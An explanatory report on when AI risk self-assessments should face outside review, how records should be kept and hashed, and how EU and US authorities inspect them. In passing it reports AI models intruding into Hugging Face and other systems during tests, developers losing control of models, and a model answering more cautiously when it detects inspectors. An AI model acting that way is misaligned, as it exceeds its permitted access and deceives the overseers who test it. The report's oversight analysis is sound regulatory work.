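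The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, gives examples that help show where the boundary lies. Suppose Ostler sells a tool that sorts job applications into folders by the post applied for. That is probably a narrow procedural task. If the tool also labels applications "useful" or "less useful", that is a value judgement, and the tool loses the exemption. If it ranks applicants by how well they would do the job, it profiles them and can't be exempt. Ostler can't make the ranking tool exempt just by telling customers that a human must approve each result. It also can't split the software into harmless-looking modules that together shape the decision, because the Commission would treat them as one system, as it would AI agents that work together.

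The Commission wants providers to read the four conditions narrowly, but it also says that a system that meets one of them needs no separate assessment of whether it is dangerous. This rule makes the exemption easier to apply, since a company can describe a task more reliably than it can estimate a risk, but it can also exempt dangerous systems. For example, the Act gives detecting duplicate documents as an example of a narrow procedural task, yet a tool that wrongly marks the key evidence in an asylum case as a duplicate could do great harm.

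The provider must write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale. Under the draft guidelines, it should record the system's intended purpose, why the system falls under Annex III, which condition exempts it and why that condition applies, and why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in a public EU database and hand over the assessment if an authority requests it. An authority that disagrees can reclassify the system.

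Under the 2026 amendments, a provider must still state in the database which condition it relies on, but no longer has to add a short summary of its grounds. A journalist or a rival company can therefore see that Ostler claims a "narrow procedural task", but not why. The saving doesn't seem worth it, because outsiders could have used the summaries to spot some bad classifications at almost no public cost.

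### The code for general-purpose models

Article 43 covers AI systems, and the models they are built on follow different rules. The Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to assess and reduce that risk. Providers can use a voluntary code to show that they do so. The safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, commits signatories to a full risk assessment at least before they put a model on the market.

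As the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains, independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions.

A company is exempt if it can demonstrate that its model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been shown to comply with the code. Comparable performance on benchmarks is part of the evidence. The exemption makes sense for a smaller version of a model that outsiders have tested, and OpenAI reasoned similarly about Terra and Luna. But if a company compares each new model with the one before, small differences could add up until outsiders have tested nothing close to its latest release.

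A company is also exempt if it cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. Without this exception, a shortage of evaluators could keep a safe model off the market, but the exception may also make outside testing less common when evaluators are scarce. A good evaluator might also turn down a company that insisted on a veto over publication, and the company might then report that nobody suitable was available.

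ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* counts external evaluations among the code's strengths but warns of "potential loopholes". The exceptions are probably the most important loopholes, but there are others. Between full assessments, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations at points they choose, such as after a certain amount of training or when a wider group of users gets access. Those evaluations do not have to meet the standards for a full assessment, so outsiders need not take part. An internal-only model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion might never reach an outside evaluator.

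The code also has limited legal force. Following it does not prove compliance or give a company the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not asked for any such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

### Triggers in other laws

| Trigger | Measure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Type of use | EU AI Act, for biometrics | Notified body, unless the provider has applied full standards |
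| Training compute, as a sign of systemic risk | EU code of practice | External evaluation, with two exceptions |
| Training compute and revenue | Illinois Act | Yearly independent audit |
| Revenue and spending on AI | Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) | Continuing assessment by a licensed reviewer |
| Spending on frontier research | California ASSURE Act (bill) | Evaluators assigned by the state |
| Power to influence public opinion | China's security assessment rules | Assessment by the provider or an assessor it hires |

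Lawmakers favor compute thresholds because a company can measure compute before a model is finished, which leaves time to find a reviewer. The EU and the American states set different thresholds. The first draft of the EU code applied to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a level GPT-4 had probably passed, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The Illinois threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26.

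Compute is only a rough guide to danger. A small model trained on the right biological data could help a terrorist more than a larger one used mostly to write emails. Developers also keep getting more capability from the same compute, so a fixed compute threshold exempts more capable models over time.

A revenue threshold spares small companies an expense they might not survive. But two companies could train equally dangerous models in Illinois, and only the one with more than $500 million in revenue would need an audit. That difference is hard to defend based on risk, but a lawmaker might reasonably accept it to protect start-ups.

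Under China's 2018 rules, which now cover generative AI, a provider must carry out a security assessment when it launches a service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. It must do so again if new technology or a large rise in users significantly changes that influence, if harmful content spreads in a way that shows its safeguards are inadequate, or if the authorities tell it to. The provider may do each assessment itself or hire an outside firm, and then submits the results to the state. A company with a weak assessment has little reason to hire a strict outsider, so the choice of assessor probably matters less than what officials do with the report.

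### When a review is worth its cost

All these triggers are attempts to guess where outside review would do more good than harm. A simple test makes the guess explicit. Review is worth its cost if

q × d × H > C + (1 − q) × f × D

where:

- q is the chance that self-assessment wrongly clears a system;
- d is the chance that the reviewer catches the error;
- H is the harm that the error would cause on average;
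- C is the cost of the review;
- f is the chance that the reviewer wrongly objects to a safe system;
- D is the cost of the delay that follows a false alarm.

The left side is the harm that review prevents on average. The right side is the price of the review plus the average cost of false alarms.

In an invented example, self-assessment of a frontier model is wrong 2% of the time, and each error causes an expected $5 billion of harm, such as a 1% chance of a $500 billion disaster. An outside review costs $5 million. It raises a false alarm for one safe model in ten, and each false alarm costs $200 million in delay.

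Review costs $5 million plus 0.98 × 0.10 × $200 million, or $24.6 million in total. If the reviewer catches half of the errors, review prevents 0.02 × 0.50 × $5 billion = $50 million of harm, about twice its cost. If the reviewer catches only a tenth of them, review prevents $10 million of harm and isn't worth it. Review breaks even when the reviewer catches 24.6% of the errors.

Almost 80% of the cost in this example comes from false alarms. Halving the rate of false alarms would save $9.8 million, compared with $2.5 million from halving the reviewer's fee. Companies that complain about delay therefore have a better argument than those that complain about fees, and a regulator could help most by requiring reviewers who can settle doubtful results quickly.

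The test also shows why a developer might turn down a review that the public should want. The developer pays for the review and the delay, while other people suffer most of the harm. If the developer expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm, the review with a 50% detection rate would be worth $5 million to it, less than the $24.6 million cost.

The formula leaves out how a review can change behavior. A developer that expects a review may test more carefully, as the Gujarat plants polluted less when their auditors became more honest. But a clean review may make everyone less careful afterwards.

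### Inputs nobody can estimate well

The cost of a review is the easiest input to estimate. METR's 11-week study at Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks, which would cost around $275,000 at an assumed $10,000 per person-week. Computing, security and a broader scope would add to this, but a regulator could get quotes for them. Developers know what delay costs them, though they have a reason to exaggerate it.

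The average harm depends mostly on disasters that have never happened. If the chance of the $500 billion disaster were 0.1% instead of 1%, the average harm in the example would fall to $500 million, and review would fail the test even with a perfect reviewer. Experts could easily disagree about that chance by more than a factor of ten.

Nobody knows how often self-assessments wrongly clear dangerous systems. METR's handful of reviews at one willing company can't establish a 2% error rate. The worst errors may also take years to discover.

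The detection rate, d, may be the most troublesome because it concerns only the errors that the developer has already missed, which are likely to be the hard ones. A reviewer who reruns the developer's tests will tend to miss the same faults, so a good record at finding ordinary mistakes is weak evidence about d. But researchers can measure detection, unlike the harm from a disaster. They could plant faults in a model or its paperwork, give it to a review team that doesn't know what they are, and count how many the team finds. A regulator could do this with every firm that wants to audit frontier developers.

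### Where to draw the line

The EU lets providers of hiring, credit and education systems assess themselves by default. Supporters of this default can point out that most systems could do only limited harm. Suppose an undetected fault in Ostler's hiring software would cause $10 million of harm, a review costs $200,000 and a false alarm costs $2 million. Suppose also that the reviewer catches half of the errors in Ostler's self-assessments and raises false alarms on a tenth of safe systems. If the self-assessments are wrong 5% of the time, review prevents an average of $250,000 of harm but costs $390,000, including false alarms, so it isn't worthwhile. If they are wrong 10% of the time, it prevents $500,000 of harm and costs $380,000. The case for the default therefore depends on how often self-assessments are wrong, which nobody has measured.

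The dollar figures also make the default look better than it is. People who lose a job offer because of a biased ranking seldom find out why, so estimates of harm rarely include their losses. Some people would object to putting a dollar value on discrimination at all.

Requiring outside review for all high-risk systems would remove the need to know the error rate, and it would treat a hiring tool as seriously as a face-recognition system. The main problem is capacity. If notified bodies had to assess every system in all eight areas, many would hurry, and the detection rate would fall. In the frontier example, a fall from 50% to 10% is enough to make review a waste of money, and rushed reviews would also give false comfort. Universal review would also make high-risk status more expensive, which would give companies more reason to claim the Article 6 exemption by describing a product as performing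 a narrow procedural task, a claim no outsider checks before sale.

If the aim is to put scarce reviewers where the possible harm is greatest, the strongest single rule is to review the most capable models. But somebody has to establish which models those are. Compute thresholds will miss some dangerous models, and developers usually run the capability tests, so regulators who rely on those tests depend on the developer. A sensible compromise is to use compute to decide which models need a short outside capability test, and to use the result to decide which need a full review. The EU code asks signatories to estimate when they will have a model that passes their next risk tier, which would help reviewers prepare in time.

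A past failure is good evidence that a company's self-assessments are unreliable. If an incident raises the estimated error rate in the frontier example from 2% to 10%, even a reviewer who catches a tenth of errors would prevent $50 million of harm at a cost of $23 million. Under China's rules, an incident can trigger an outside assessment. The EU code directs signatories to reassess their safety frameworks after serious incidents and near misses that suggest unacceptable risk, but they may do this themselves.

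But review after failure comes too late for the first victims, and it can discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic found its models' intrusions by searching its own records. If each discovery had automatically led to a costly outside review, a less conscientious company might not have searched. Regulators could reduce this disincentive by giving companies that report their own near misses a shorter review than those that hide them.

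A regulator could use random checks to estimate how often the remaining self-assessments are wrong, which these triggers do not reveal. If outside reviewers checked 200 randomly chosen self-assessments and found 10 systems that should not have passed, the error rate would be at least about 5%, allowing for sampling error and assuming no false alarms. If tests with planted faults had shown that those reviewers catch only half of errors, the true rate would be closer to 10%, which is enough to make outside review worthwhile in the hiring example.

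## What records must be kept, and for how long

Outside reviewers can check an old self-assessment only if the company kept the evidence behind it. By the time they review it, the model may be off the market, the engineers may work elsewhere and the test software may no longer run.

### What belongs in the file

Suppose that Ostler's file states that the chatbot's filter blocked 391 of 400 dangerous requests about medicine doses. An official who reads this in 2031 wants to know whether it was true, and whether it was a good enough reason to release the chatbot. For that, the file needs to contain:

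- The exact model version. Companies often update a model without changing its name, so the file should identify the weights, the connected tools and the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) on the day of the test.
- The test prompts and settings, including the languages, the number of attempts and the "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary.
- The effort that testers spent drawing out the model's abilities. If an attack works once in 100 tries, a tester who tries it once has a 1% chance of seeing it work, and one who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance.
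- The raw outputs, meaning the model's full answers, because a score depends on how somebody graded them.
- Failed tests, including tests that broke, such as Anthropic's incomplete scan of its training tasks.
- The safeguards that were on during each test. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test with most of theirs off.
- Dissent. If two engineers thought that 400 conversations were too few, the file should include their reasons and the answer they got.
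- The name of the person who decided, the date, and what that person had read.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a "Model Report" that describes how they ran and scored each evaluation, how they drew out the model's abilities and how they decided to go ahead. They must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. These requirements do not specifically mention disagreement among staff.

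The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to show a reader what the test looked like, but not to check the results. If the signatory graded 2% of the answers wrongly, five samples have about a 10% chance of including one of those answers, while 100 samples have an 87% chance. The AI Office can ask for a larger set, which a signatory could not provide if it had deleted its raw outputs after choosing five.

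Signatories must also keep track of their key decisions, but they don't have to collect this information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. This saves work, but it also means that someone may write the account of a 2028 decision in 2031, already knowing how it turned out. A dated note written on the day of the decision would take ten minutes and be much better evidence.

### Showing that nobody changed the file

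After the pharmacist's complaint, someone at Ostler might be tempted to change "9 missed" to "0 missed" in the old file. Hashes, timestamps and version histories make such a change hard to hide.

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns any file, however long, into a code of 64 characters. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same code, but changing even one character in the file gives a completely different code.

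If only Ostler holds the codes, it can edit the file and calculate new ones. A safer procedure goes like this:

1. On the day of the decision, Ostler's staff calculate a hash for every document, test log and output, and list the hashes in an index.
2. They hash the index and send that one code to an outside timestamping service, which signs it together with the date and time. The service never sees the file itself.
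3. When staff revise the assessment, they save a new version and note who changed what, and why. The new index includes the hash of the old index, which makes it hard to remove an earlier version unnoticed.
4. Years later, an official recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signed code and the index.

If one log no longer matches, the official knows which one changed. The version history may then show an innocent reason for the change, since companies do find and correct miscounted results.

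None of this shows that the file was true when it was created. If Ostler's staff invented the results on the first day, the hashes will still match. Ostler could also timestamp both an accurate index and a flattering one, then later produce only the flattering one. That would be much riskier if Ostler had to send the code to the competent authority instead of a private service, because the authority would have received both codes.

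The EU code has a simpler safeguard. When signatories update a Model Report, they add a version number, the date and a log of what changed and why, and give the AI Office access within five business days. If the AI Office saves its own copy, the company can't rewrite that version. But the underlying test logs usually stay with the company.

The code's separate transparency chapter covers a model's general documentation. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws, has signatories control this documentation for quality and integrity and protect it from "unintended alterations". A manager who changes a 9 to a 0 does so intentionally, so protection against that kind of change depends mostly on the integrity requirement. The chapter encourages signatories to follow established technical standards but does not name a method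 such as hashing.

### The legal minimums

| Rule | What the company must keep | For how long | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical and quality-management documents, notified bodies' decisions, declaration of conformity | 10 years | The system goes on the market or into service |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs under the provider's control | At least 6 months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it | Not stated |
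| EU code, safety chapter | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards | At least 10 years | The model goes on the market |
| EU code, safety chapter | Information on serious incidents | At least 5 years | The date of the document or the incident, whichever is later |
| EU code, transparency chapter | Earlier versions of the model documentation | 10 years | The model goes on the market |
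| California SB 53 | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years | Not stated |
| California privacy rules | Every version of a risk assessment | While the use of data continues or 5 years, whichever is later | For the 5 years, completion of the assessment |
| California privacy rules | Cybersecurity audit documents | At least 5 years | Completion of the audit |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years | Not stated |
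| Illinois Act | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years | Not stated |
| Illinois Act | Unredacted audit report | While "a frontier model is deployed", plus 5 years | For the 5 years, the end of deployment |

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires companies to prepare and keep documents on the safety measures they take for "high-impact" AI. The Act does not specify how many years companies must keep them and leaves the details to implementing rules.

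#### Europe

The ten-year rule for high-risk systems, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*, will apply from the same dates as the other high-risk duties. Banks and other financial institutions that are already required to keep records under EU financial law must keep the technical documentation with those records.

The retention period starts when a system goes on the market, so it can end while people still use the system. If Ostler first sells its hiring software in January 2028 and counts the period from that sale, it could discard the documents in January 2038, even if an employer still uses the same version to rank applicants.

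Logs are the records that a system creates automatically as it runs. Article 19 of the Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires them to be kept for at least six months unless other law, particularly privacy law, provides otherwise. Six months is short for hiring software. A rejected applicant who first hears about the ranking after eight months could find that Ostler still has 200 pages on how it designed the software but no record of what the software did with the application. The Act leaves Ostler to decide initially how long a period suits the tool's purpose, though Ostler would have trouble justifying six months.

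#### The American states

The American frontier laws require much less. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. New York and Illinois have the same rule. The rule doesn't cover the test logs, raw outputs or internal messages behind the published summary. A developer that publishes a two-page summary without redactions doesn't have to keep any information under this rule.

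New York nearly had a much better record-keeping rule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, required large developers to record the tests and results used in any assessment that the Act or their own safety rules called for. Developers had to include enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and keep the records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. Governor Hochul signed that version in December 2025, but an amendment she signed in March 2026 repealed it. The only record-keeping rule in the replacement text from the New York State Senate is the five-year rule for redacted information.

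The dropped rule was the only one in the three states that addressed what a later reviewer most needs. One argument for dropping it was that it applied only "as and when reasonably possible", which gave a reluctant developer some room to avoid complying. Another was that developers find it easier to follow similar laws in every state, but legislators could have kept the rule and still copied the rest of California's law.

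California's privacy rules are stricter about records than its frontier law. They apply to businesses whose use of personal information poses a significant risk to privacy. Section 7155 of the regulations published by the state's privacy agency, the CPPA (2026), covers the timing and retention of risk assessments. According to Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026), a business must review its assessment at least every three years, update it within 45 days of a material change that increases the risks, and keep every version. A business that was already using data this way before 2026 has until the end of 2027 to complete its first assessment. A separate five-year retention minimum applies to cybersecurity audits (Alston & Bird, 2026).

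Suppose Ostler completes a privacy assessment on 10 January 2027 and stops using the data on 1 February 2030. It must keep the assessment until 10 January 2032. If it instead uses the data until June 2035, it must keep the 2027 version until then, but could delete it immediately afterwards. The latest version should be at most three years old by then, so Ostler would have to keep that version for at least two more years.

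A Californian company may therefore have to record every change between drafts of its privacy assessment of a hiring tool, but not have to keep test logs from its assessment of whether a model could help build a biological weapon.

### An Illinois example

The Illinois General Assembly's Act requires a large developer to keep an auditor's unredacted report on its compliance for as long as "a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". If a developer deploys a model on 1 March 2028, receives the auditor's report in November 2028 and withdraws the model on 1 September 2030, it must keep the report until 1 September 2035.

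On launch day, the developer also published a summary of its risk assessment with one paragraph blacked out. It must keep that paragraph for five years, but the Act does not state when the five years begin. They end on 1 March 2033 if they begin on publication, or on 10 January 2033 if they begin when an employee wrote the paragraph, say on 10 January 2028. A cautious company would count from the latest possible date. Under either reading, the developer could delete the paragraph more than two years before it may delete an audit report that discusses the paragraph.

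The audit report's deadline is also ambiguous, because "a frontier model" could mean this model or any model. If any model counts, and the developer keeps a successor on the market until 1 June 2034, the developer must keep the 2028 report until 1 June 2039. Under that reading, a company that always has a frontier model on the market could never discard an audit report.

The wording slightly favours the "any model" reading. New York's original Act used "a frontier model" in its rule on keeping safety protocols and "the frontier model" a few lines later in its rule on test records, so its drafters may have meant two different things. Illinois used "a frontier model". DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, also gives the period as "for as long as they deploy a frontier model", plus five years. But a duty that may never end is unusual, and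 legislators who wanted one could easily have written it plainly.

The narrower reading is also hard to apply. An Illinois audit covers the company's compliance, so one report may discuss four models with four withdrawal dates, and some models have no withdrawal date. A model the company uses only internally is never "deployed" in the Act's sense. If a developer lets people download a model, copies stay in use after the developer stops offering it.

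It is sensible to keep the report itself indefinitely, since storing a few hundred pages costs almost nothing. The state has less power over a developer that doesn't, because the Act's list of violations that carry a civil penalty does not include failing to keep a record.

### How records fail

#### The auditor leaves with nothing

Illinois lets a developer stop its auditor from copying, keeping or removing materials. A developer that does so holds the only copy of the evidence. If someone challenges the audit in 2032, the auditor will have only the signed report, a description of the kinds of information it reviewed and its staff's memories.

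This is awkward for an auditor who must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, since auditors normally keep work papers to show how they reached their conclusions. Legislators seem to have expected such papers to exist, because the Act exempts any auditors' notes and work papers that reach the state from freedom-of-information requests.

As a compromise, the auditor could leave every document on the developer's premises and take away a list of their hashes. The list would reveal almost nothing about the contents, but it would later show whether the developer had produced the same documents that the auditor read. It would not stop the developer from losing them. A very short record, such as a single score, needs some random characters added before it is hashed, because otherwise somebody could hash every possible score until one matched.

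#### The company closes

An AI start-up may not survive the ten years for which its documents must be kept. Article 18 requires each EU member state to decide how a provider's documents will remain available to the authorities if the provider goes bankrupt or ceases its activity. Zenner, in *The EU AI Act*, a guide to the member states' duties, found no specific deadline for making these arrangements.

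The Illinois Act has no comparable rule. A liquidator who is trying to pay creditors has little reason to keep renting storage for old test logs, and might sell them with the rest of the company's data. Requiring high-risk providers to deposit an encrypted copy with a third party would solve most of this problem, though small companies would have to pay for it.

None of the rules in the table expressly requires a company to keep a model's weights. Once a developer deletes the weights of a retired model, nobody can repeat a test on it, however well the file describes the procedure.

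#### The records are dangerous

The most useful raw outputs can also be dangerous if they are not stored securely. If a model correctly explained how to make a pathogen more infectious, a reviewer needs to read that answer to judge the test, but a terrorist could use it. Tests of hacking ability may produce working attacks on software that people still use.

Other outputs contain personal data. OpenAI tested Sol partly on past ChatGPT conversations, and some users tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Replacing names with codes helps, but a reader can still identify some people from the details of their conversations.

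A company could keep such material in a separate store, encrypt it, and require two people to approve each access. The main file would contain the scores and a description and hash of each output. If the company had to delete a conversation for privacy reasons, the file would still show that the conversation had existed and how the testers had graded it, although nobody could check the grade.

#### The file is complete but misleading

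A company can keep every record the law requires and still mislead readers. Ostler's English-only tests would be just as misleading with every conversation correctly scored and hashed, as would Anthropic's staff survey with all 16 answers preserved.

Selective filing is harder to spot because everything in the file can be true. For example, Ostler's staff might try 12 versions of a test and file only the one with the best result. The best defence is to write down the test plan, hash it and timestamp it before testing starts. If the plan lists 12 tests and the file contains nine, an official can ask about the other three. Staff could still run secret trials before writing the plan, but they would have to hide them deliberately, which people are less willing to do than leave out a disappointing result.

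### Is long retention worth the trouble?

Storage is cheap, so cost is a weak objection to keeping records. Anthropic's search for past intrusions covered about 481 million transcripts. If each took up 100 kilobytes, they would total about 48 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing them for ten years would cost about $115,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer. A small company would pay less because it would have far fewer transcripts.

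The bigger costs are in labour. Someone has to separate the dangerous outputs from the harmless ones, remove personal data, answer requests and keep old test software running. If the company is sued, lawyers may have to read much of the file. These costs grow with the size of the file, which is a reason to choose its contents carefully but a weak reason to delete the parts that explain the decision.

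Security is the better objection to keeping records longer. Each additional year gives attackers more time to steal the file, and an archive of everything a model revealed about weapons would be an attractive target. Information about a software weakness becomes much less useful to them once everyone has installed the fix, but biological weaknesses have no comparable fix. For the most dangerous outputs, a company might reasonably keep the full text for only a year or two, let an outside reviewer confirm the grading in that time, and keep the hashes and the reviewer's signed note for the full period. This loses some evidence, but theft of the archive could cause more harm than that loss.

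Long retention may also make people more guarded. An engineer who knows that a court could read her objections in 2035 may raise them in conversation rather than in writing. Selbst's worry about less frank assessments applies especially to dissent, because it is the part of the file that a company's lawyers will like least. Requiring companies to record dissent would help a little, since a file with no disagreement in it would then look odd.

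When the retention period starts probably matters as much as how long it lasts. Records on the model in the Illinois example would have to be kept until 1 September 2035 if the period is five years from withdrawal, and until 1 March 2038 under the European approach of ten years from release. The Illinois period ends later for a model that stays on the market for more than five years. Most frontier models are replaced sooner than that, but hiring software or a medical device may stay in use for 15 years, and a fault may be discovered only in the last year. A period of ten years from release or five from withdrawal, whichever ends later, would cover both cases.

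## How an authority inspects an assessment

Government officials will never open most of these files. An authority with a few dozen staff usually opens one because somebody has complained or something has gone wrong.

The EU has set up several channels for such warnings. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that a company that builds its own system on someone else's general-purpose model can complain that the model's provider has broken the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office also has tools for whistleblowers and other complaints, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A panel of independent scientists can send the office a "qualified alert" about a model that worries them.

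All of these channels depend on somebody noticing a problem. A pharmacist can see that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, but a rejected job applicant can't see how the hiring software ranked anyone. An authority that only follows up complaints will seldom inspect hiring software, so it should also open some files at random.

### What the officials do at Ostler

After the pharmacist's complaint about Ostler's chatbot, the officials first send Ostler a written request for the risk assessment, the test logs with the raw outputs, the version history and the name of the person who approved the release. They list these items because a request for "all relevant documents" might produce three files or 40,000. They also set a deadline and tell Ostler to stop any routine deletion.

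Next they check whether the file is complete by comparing it with what the law requires and then looking for gaps within it. If the assessment cites a test report of 3 March, that report should be in the file. They also recalculate any hashes Ostler made. This takes a day or two, requires little knowledge of AI, and catches companies that put the file together in a hurry after the letter arrived.

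The officials then compare the conclusions with the test data. Ostler wrote that its filter blocked 391 of 400 dangerous requests. The officials count the results themselves and regrade some of the answers before looking at Ostler's grades, because someone at Ostler may have counted an answer like "I'm not a doctor, but most adults take..." as a blocked request.

Interviews work best later in the inspection, when the officials know what to ask. They interview the tester and the manager separately so that neither can copy the other's account. The most useful question is probably "What did you want to test but didn't have time for?" An honest tester may reveal a gap that the file doesn't mention, such as a lack of testing in Turkish.

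The officials also test the chatbot, at first through an ordinary account that Ostler can't link to them. Otherwise, Ostler could give them a stricter filter than its customers get. The model itself might also answer more cautiously if it detected that they were officials, as Transluce's experiment suggests. The officials then ask Ostler for the version it assessed, because the current one may be different. They ask both versions in Turkish about medicine doses and get dangerous answers from each.

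Finally, the inspectors write down what they examined, what they found and what they could not check, and they let Ostler correct factual mistakes. Ostler did hold its 400 conversations and counted the results correctly, but all the conversations were in English.

In an emergency, the officials would test the chatbot on the first day and read the file later.

### How many records to check

Two officials could regrade 400 answers in a day or so, but the tests of a frontier model can produce hundreds of thousands. For those, they have to check a sample. If a share p of the records is defective and the officials check n records at random, their chance of finding at least one defect is

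1 − (1 − p)^n

Each record has a 1 − p chance of being sound, so the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one is not sound is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share of records that are defective | 20 checks | 59 checks | 299 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 26% |

To have a 95% chance of finding a defect, the officials need to check about 3 ÷ p records, where p is the share of records that are defective. The total number of records hardly matters. If 5% are defective, 59 checks work about as well on 400,000 records as on 4,000. With only 400 records, the chance of finding a defect rises slightly, to about 96%.

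The formula assumes that the officials recognise every defect they look at. If they recognise only half, a 5% defect rate has the same effect as a 2.5% rate, and they need 119 checks instead of 59.

If 5% or more of the records in a file were defective, officials would probably find at least one defect in a random sample of 59. But they would almost certainly miss a single disastrous answer among 400,000. Officials should therefore use random samples to look for ordinary carelessness and search separately for rare, serious failures, for example by reading every answer about nerve agents.

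The formula also fails if Ostler chooses the records. Its staff might offer 59 "representative" conversations in good faith and still pick tidy ones. The officials should get a complete numbered list, have Ostler confirm that it is final, and then draw the numbers themselves. If they skip a step and take 59 records from the same Tuesday, they learn little about other days.

Even a proper random sample can include very few cases from a small group. If 5% of a company's test conversations are in Turkish, 59 random checks will include about three of them. Officials who suspect a problem with Turkish should sample those conversations separately.

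Sampling cannot reveal a test that Ostler never ran. The officials could read all 400 conversations and find no defect, because each one is a good record of an English conversation. To notice the missing tests, they need a list from outside the test file of what Ostler should have tested. Ostler's advertising might list the chatbot's languages, and Illinois will require frontier developers to publish the languages that each new model supports.

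An invented test record is a little easier to catch, because real tests leave traces elsewhere. A company that claims to have run a million test conversations should have a bill for the computing.

### The EU's powers over high-risk systems

The Act's market surveillance rules, published by the European Commission as *Article 74*, entitle an authority to full access to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, but only as far as the authority's task requires. The authority may get this access remotely where appropriate. The high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

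Source code is harder to get. The authority must give reasons for its request and meet both of these conditions:

- it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements;
- it has exhausted the tests and checks that it can make with the provider's data and documents, or they have proved insufficient.

Suppose Ostler's hiring software rejects far more women than men. The authority reruns Ostler's tests and confirms the difference, but neither the data nor the documentation explains it. The authority could then ask for the code, though Ostler could have refused the same request on the first day.

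The order is sensible, because source code is valuable and an inspector would often learn less from it than from the data. But Article 74 doesn't mention model weights, and for software of this kind an inspector would often learn more from the weights than from the code.

General EU product law also lets officials make unannounced visits, and buy a product under a false identity and take it apart. The AI Act lets them use both powers remotely. An official could therefore pose as a small employer, subscribe to Ostler's hiring software and feed it 200 invented applications.

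### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, the European Commission does the inspecting. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires and for any other information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission sends the request. Lawyers may answer on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

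The Commission can also evaluate the model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then evaluate the model only to check compliance after the provider's information proved insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, for example after a qualified alert. For a systemic risk, it doesn't have to go through all the documents first.

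The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may demand access through an API, as a customer's software would use, and may also ask for the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model. It can ask to change the state of the system while it is running. If the evaluation requires it, the Commission can have every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

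The Commission may also order the provider to switch off any logging that would track what the inspectors do. Otherwise, the provider could read the inspectors' prompts, learn what worried them, and repair those particular faults before the evaluation ended.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work on its behalf. Before appointing them, it must consider any ownership, management or staff they share with a provider, and any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically rule an expert out, which is probably necessary because most organisations that know how to test frontier models have worked with the companies that make them. The provider may object to an expert but can't veto the appointment.

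Articles 91 and 92 don't mention interviews or searches of premises. The AI Office can talk to a provider's staff if the provider agrees, but neither article lets it summon the engineer who ran a test. This is a serious gap, given how much METR learned at Anthropic by asking follow-up questions.

If an inspection reveals an urgent danger, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. If a case may end in a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence.

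### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reports that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests to the news site Euractiv without naming the recipients. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft by humans or by AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission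 can send a second, and a company that ignores both risks a fine.

The intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models soon dominated the work. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case, as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, according to the European Commission.

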